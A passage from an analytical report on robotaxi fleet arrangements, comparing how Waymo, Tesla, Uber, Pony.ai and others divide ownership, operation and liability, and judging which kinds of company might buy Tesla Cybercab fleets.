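Building the whole car gives Tesla this cost advantage but also makes it more dependent on one design. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the company avoids the dispute over the Cybercab's certification, and its staff can drive a stuck car away. Waymo can also move its driving system to another carmaker's vehicle.

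### Who fills each role

Crash liability is the hardest role for an outsider to assign. When Pony.ai's finance chief explained the joint-fleet model, for example, he covered the cars, passengers and maintenance, but 每经网 does not quote him on who pays after a crash. The table's last column is therefore an inference from who supplies the software and who maintains the car. Contracts and local law could assign liability differently.

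| Arrangement | Builds the car | Supplies the driving system | Owns the car | Runs the depot | Sells the ride | Probably bears liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on its own app | Jaguar, Zeekr; Toyota from 2027 | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo or a partner such as Moove or Avis | Waymo | Mainly Waymo |
| Waymo in Austin and Atlanta | The same carmakers | Waymo | Waymo | Uber | Uber | Mainly Waymo |
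| Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox |
| Uber with Lucid and Nuro | Lucid | Nuro | Uber or a fleet partner | Uber or a fleet partner | Uber | Nuro and the car's owner |
| Moia in Hamburg | Volkswagen | Mobileye | Moia | Moia | Moia, free in July 2026 | Moia and Mobileye |
| Pony.ai's joint fleets | Toyota, BAIC or GAC | Pony.ai | Outside partner | Local operator | Uber, Verne or another app | Pony.ai and the operator |
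| WeRide abroad | Partner carmaker | WeRide | Local partner | Local partner | Often Uber | WeRide and the local partner |
| Baidu on Uber | Partner carmaker | Baidu | Baidu or a local partner | Baidu or a local partner | Uber | Baidu and any local operator |
| Tesla, own-and-operate model | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
| Tesla, platform model | Tesla | Tesla | Fleet operator | Fleet operator | Tesla | Tesla and the fleet operator |

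## Who might buy Cybercab fleets

As of December 5, 2026, no company appears to have announced a Cybercab order or a fleet agreement with Tesla, or to have publicly turned the car down. The closest to a declared buyer is KIDZ AI, the coding school that wants 500 Tesla robotaxis but could not pay for them out of its own resources. Teslarati mentions unnamed "high-profile figures" who plan to buy fleets if Tesla allows it.

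Demand looks much firmer than this in Basenor's *73,000 Sign Up for Cybercab Fleet* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories that reports 73,000 clicks on the fleet-purchase form by September 5. The headline calls these sign-ups, but clicking is free, and a click may come from a curious fan. If one click in a hundred came from a company that wanted ten cars, Tesla would have inquiries for 7,300 Cybercabs, but at one in ten thousand the total would be about 70.

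The rest has to be inferred from what likely buyers need and what they have said about robotaxis, usually other companies' robotaxis.

### Ride-hailing companies

Uber has the money and the passengers for a Cybercab fleet. In August it was planning to spend $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis in 15 cities, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). At $29,990 each, 120,000 Cybercabs would cost $3.6 billion.

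Uber is also willing to own cars or have its partners own them. Chapman (2026) reports in *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* that Uber or its fleet partners expect to buy 10,000 self-driving versions of the Rivian R2, an electric SUV, in addition to the Lucids Uber has agreed to deploy. The Rivian deal could grow to 50,000 cars.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has sought a partnership with Tesla since at least early 2025. After talking to Musk, he said that Tesla wanted to "build it alone" but that Uber would love to work with it, according to Fortune's *Uber CEO says Musk wants to go alone on Tesla robotaxi rollout* (2025). He later told a conference audience that Uber was the "ticket" to earning the most from Tesla's robotaxis, according to Sri's *Uber CEO Renews Robotaxi Pitch To Tesla CEO Elon Musk*. Longport's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Hopes To Incorporate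 Tesla Robotaxis On Its Platform* describes him as still optimistic. In these pitches he was asking for Teslas on Uber's app, not offering to buy them.

Uber may still have good reason to buy Cybercabs. Sherwood News' *Uber has some autonomous ride hailing lessons for Tesla* describes Khosrowshahi's argument that Uber can handle busy and quiet hours better than a company with only robotaxis, because human drivers log on when demand rises. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars on Friday evening and 400 on Tuesday morning. Tesla could run 1,000 Cybercabs and leave 600 parked on Tuesday, or run 400 and make passengers wait on Friday. Uber could keep 400 Cybercabs busy nearly all the time and use human drivers for the Friday rush. Each Cybercab would then earn more for Uber than for Tesla, so both could gain from a sale.

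Companies with competing apps can also cooperate. According to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026), Waymo offers rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, and Zoox put its vehicles on Uber for the first time in November, bringing the number of Uber's autonomous partners to more than 30.

But Tesla, unlike Waymo and Zoox, would be asking Uber to buy a car that stops working if the supplier withdraws its software. Because that software would drive every trip, Tesla could also learn where Uber's passengers travel and station its own cars there. Singh describes Khosrowshahi as wanting developers to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, the booking and the payment, which Tesla also wants to control. Buying Cybercabs for Tesla's app would help Tesla bypass Uber sooner. The strategist Grayson Brulte warned in Axios' *Uber sees opportunity,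 not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) that Uber could lose its place in the business if Tesla and Waymo bypass it.

Uber seems unlikely to buy Cybercabs unless Tesla lets it run the cars on Uber's app for as long as they last. An agreement to put Tesla-owned cars on Uber would be easier to reach, because Uber would risk little money and Tesla could leave at any time.

Lyft already has a supplier that will let it control the bookings, which Tesla won't. Lyft has reserved hundreds of cars from the developer Tensor for its own fleet, according to Particle.news' *Lyft Strikes Tensor Deal to Buy and Operate Factory‑Integrated Robotaxis*. The cars will arrive with Lyft's platform installed, and the two companies expect to deploy them from 2027. The Tensor car has more than 100 sensors, so it will probably cost far more than a Cybercab, but Lyft seems willing to pay more for control of the bookings.

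### Taxi and limousine firms

Taxi companies have bought hundreds of Teslas. Dubai's transport authority agreed in 2017 to buy 200 for the emirate's taxi company, according to Fortune's *Get Ready for Tesla Taxis in Dubai* (2017). Arabia Taxi, another Dubai company, ordered 269 Model 3s, according to Teslarati's *Tesla receives massive fleet order from the UAE*. These cars had steering wheels, and the companies could send them wherever they liked. Tesla Robotaxi does not operate in Dubai, so a Cybercab would be useless there today. Uber and WeRide already offer driverless rides in the city.

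A taxi company with Cybercabs would not have to find or pay drivers. But at many American taxi companies, the drivers pay the company, leasing a cab for a fixed sum per shift and bearing the loss on a slow night. If such a company replaced a leased cab with a Cybercab, it would bear that loss itself and pay Tesla a share of what the cab earned on good nights.

A taxi company would make little use of its phone line, account customers and permits if Tesla's app supplied the passengers. Limousine firms look like even worse prospects, because their clients pay for a large car and a driver who carries the bags.

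### Rental and leasing companies

Rental companies already have much of what a robotaxi fleet needs. Hertz has more than 11,000 locations, 2,700 chargers and over half a million rental cars worth more than $12 billion, according to Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026). A trial fleet of 1,000 Cybercabs would cost $30 million, about 0.25% of the value of Hertz's rental cars. Avis Budget has more than 50 sites and 500 employees in Dallas, a city that Tesla Robotaxi serves.

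Their executives also talk openly about owning driverless cars, though the three cited here were not discussing the Cybercab. Dan Wessell of Enterprise says in Travel Weekly's *Driving force* that he expects his company to become one of the world's largest owners and operators of them. Brian Choi, who runs Avis Budget, said while discussing its Waymo contract, "We are not opposed to putting our balance sheet to work." Nils Hueske of Sixt is more cautious. He wants to start by managing a fleet in one place and thinks driverless rentals are perhaps five years away.

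Hertz has gone furthest, setting up Oro Mobility this year to look after Uber's Lucid robotaxis in San Francisco. To prepare, Hertz has 1,000 of its employees driving its cars for Uber, which lets it practice dispatching, cleaning and charging before software replaces the drivers. The Road to Autonomy's *Hertz Isn't Just a Rental Car Company Anymore* describes Oro as owning fleets as well as operating them.

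Hertz also has the best reason to be wary of Tesla. Its earlier purchase of electric cars, mostly Teslas, cost it close to $2 billion, Axios reports, and it sold off 30,000 of the electric cars. A fall in resale value hurts a rental company especially, because it normally sells its cars while they are fairly new. The resale ban in Tesla's personal-use terms would make those sales impossible. Leasing companies have the same resale problem and lack the depots and cleaning staff, and MisterGreen's losses have probably made their lenders more careful.

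A Cybercab would also make a poor rental car. Someone who rents for a weekend expects to leave the city, and the car cannot leave its service area. Rentals of an hour or two might work, but they would be hard to distinguish from taxi rides. Rental companies would therefore have to operate Cybercabs as robotaxis, which would be a new business for them.

### Companies that run depots

A depot company can profit from robotaxis without buying any. Moove and Avomo run depots that serve Waymo's cars, and Lyft's fleet unit, Flexdrive, is building an 80,000-square-foot Waymo hub in Nashville. If Tesla wanted the same service, these companies could charge for it while Tesla bore the risk of low ridership. Buying the cars would make sense only if Tesla offered better returns to owners than to contractors, or gave depot work only to companies that bought cars.

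Axios' *Cybercab fleets would need a place to sleep* describes Fleetport, a planned network of hubs that would each store, charge and clean 100 to 250 robotaxis. Its founder, Jason Maxwell, is targeting people who buy seven, ten or twenty Cybercabs and don't want to park them on a suburban street. Filling a hub would take 10 to 25 customers with ten cars each.

Maxwell has no agreement with Tesla, no institutional investors and no building under construction. Fleetport plans six hubs near airports in 2027, but Tesla offers driverless rides in only two of the six cities, Austin and Miami.

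### Investors who would pay others to run the cars

An investor with $300,000 could buy ten Cybercabs, pay a depot company to look after them and rely on Tesla to send passengers. Tesla's offer seems to suit such investors best, because they have no app or brand to protect, but they also have the least bargaining power. Axios warns that Tesla could change the terms or expand its own fleet "virtually overnight" and notes that some of Amazon's delivery partners have organized to demand better pay from the company they depend on.

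On the earlier figures, ten cars would earn their owner about $68,000 a year at a fare of $2 a mile and lose $85,000 at $1.20. Someone with ten cars in one zone could not spread that risk over several cities as a large investor could. Electrek mentions an unnamed Los Angeles company that built up a fleet between 2018 and 2020 to earn money on the Tesla Network. The income never came, and the company shut down.

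Professional investors may prefer robotaxi depots to Cybercabs. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that demand for these depots is attracting private infrastructure investors. A depot with chargers can serve Waymo if Tesla's robotaxi business disappoints, but a Cybercab cannot switch to Waymo's software.

### Airports, resorts and campuses

The idea that owners of large sites might buy Cybercabs is almost entirely inference. Their sites have short routes, slow traffic and spare parking, and the owners have a good idea of when people need to travel. A university, for example, might want a few Cybercabs to take students home at night, and two seats would often be enough.

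The main obstacle is that Tesla would have to add any site outside its service areas, and it has little reason to do that for ten cars while whole cities are still without service. Cybercabs are also poorly suited to moving crowds. After a conference dinner, a resort could move 40 guests in one bus or in 20 Cybercab trips. Tesla's Robovan, which Musk said could carry up to 20 people, would suit that job much better, but Tesla has not given it a price or a launch date.

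Another reason for an airport not to buy Cybercabs is that it would gain little from owning them, since it can charge robotaxi companies for access to its curbs and let them compete for passengers.

### Two seats

Tesla's plan assumes that most rides carry one or two people. In *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start*, Alvarez (2026) repeats this assumption as a reason for Musk's forecast that Tesla will eventually build several times more Cybercabs than all its other vehicles combined. Alvarez gives no figures to support the assumption. It is plausible, since many people take taxis alone, but a buyer would want trip records from the city where it plans to operate.

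Counting the people in each booking also overstates how many trips a Cybercab can serve. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) bars passengers under 13, so a father and his eight-year-old cannot ride even though there are only two of them. If 80% of bookings were for one or two people and a tenth of those included a child under 13, a Cybercab could serve 72% of all bookings. The share would probably be lower in Orlando, because of its theme parks, and lower still at a family resort.

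How much the two-seat limit costs an owner depends on which app takes the bookings. Tesla can send a Model Y to a family of four and keep the Cybercab for the next couple, so an owner on Tesla's app might hardly notice the limit. Uber could do the same with its other cars. A hotel with ten Cybercabs and its own booking desk would have to split the family between two cars or, if the children were under 13, call another operator.

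Luggage is less of a problem, because the trunk holds two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags, up to 220 pounds in total. That is enough for most couples going to an airport. Tesla says the trunk can instead hold two carry-ons and two golf travel bags.

### Passengers who use wheelchairs

The Cybercab's trunk holds one small, folded wheelchair. A passenger who can move to an ordinary seat may therefore be able to use the car, and Tesla has set the seats at wheelchair height to make the move easier. Someone who has to stay in their wheelchair cannot ride. The Autopian's *This tweet about the Cybercab makes me wonder if anyone at Tesla* calls it baffling that Tesla promoted the car's wheelchair features at all.

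CCD, a coalition of disability groups, has urged Congress to ensure that self-driving vehicles can carry people who remain in their wheelchairs. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a taxi company that uses ordinary cars generally doesn't have to buy wheelchair-accessible vans. But it cannot refuse a passenger who can transfer to a seat, and its drivers cannot refuse to help stow the wheelchair. A Cybercab has no driver to help, and it is unclear how a regulator would apply that duty to its owner.

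Public transit agencies face a stricter rule. When they provide rides on request, they generally have to buy accessible vehicles unless disabled passengers get equivalent service some other way. An agency could run Cybercabs alongside accessible vans, but the vans would have to come just as quickly and cost passengers no more, which would use up some of the savings.

In 2025 Tesla's app directed wheelchair users in Austin to the public paratransit service and a medical transport company, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi App Confirms Wheelchair-Accessible Rides Are Coming* (2025). A Tesla policy adviser has since told the city council in Washington, DC, that the company is developing a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi. The adviser gave no date or details, and Electrek suspects that the vehicle may be the Robovan (*Tesla says it's building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas*).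 A buyer whose city contract requires accessible rides should plan on using another company's vans.

### What each group still lacks

Potter reports that Tesla will start deliveries to individuals in Austin. If fleets are also confined to Tesla's present service areas, every early buyer would compete with Tesla's own cars, and Uber could use Cybercabs in only a few of the cities where it wants robotaxis.

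The table shows how many of five conditions for a sensible purchase each group meets. The scores are judgments about a typical company, and only "yes" answers count, including qualified ones.

| Group | Money for a trial fleet | Depots and staff | Suitable trips in today's service areas | Can accept Tesla's app | Published fleet contract | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, as robotaxis | Yes | No | 4 |
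| Investors | Yes, for a few cars | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Ride-hailing companies | Yes | Yes, through partners | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Depot companies | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Taxi firms | Varies | Yes | Yes, beside other cars | Mostly no | No | 2 |
| Airports, resorts and campuses | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No | No | 1 |

Rental companies are the first candidates, but after Hertz's losses on electric cars, they would be reckless to buy Cybercabs without a guaranteed buyback price. With that guarantee, a trial of a few hundred cars in Dallas or Austin would be reasonable, provided Tesla agreed to pay compensation if it shut the service down.

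Investors lack depot space but could rent it. They would also need a cap on Tesla's fees and some limit on how many of its own cars Tesla could add nearby. Uber's condition is harder to meet because Tesla would have to give up the bookings, which Uber cannot buy. Depot companies would have to decide whether owning the cars would earn enough more than a service contract to justify the risk.

Taxi firms would need to keep their own dispatch systems and enough other vehicles for families and wheelchair users. Owners of large sites would do better to wait until Tesla's service area includes their sites, and even then they could start by using Tesla's own cars.
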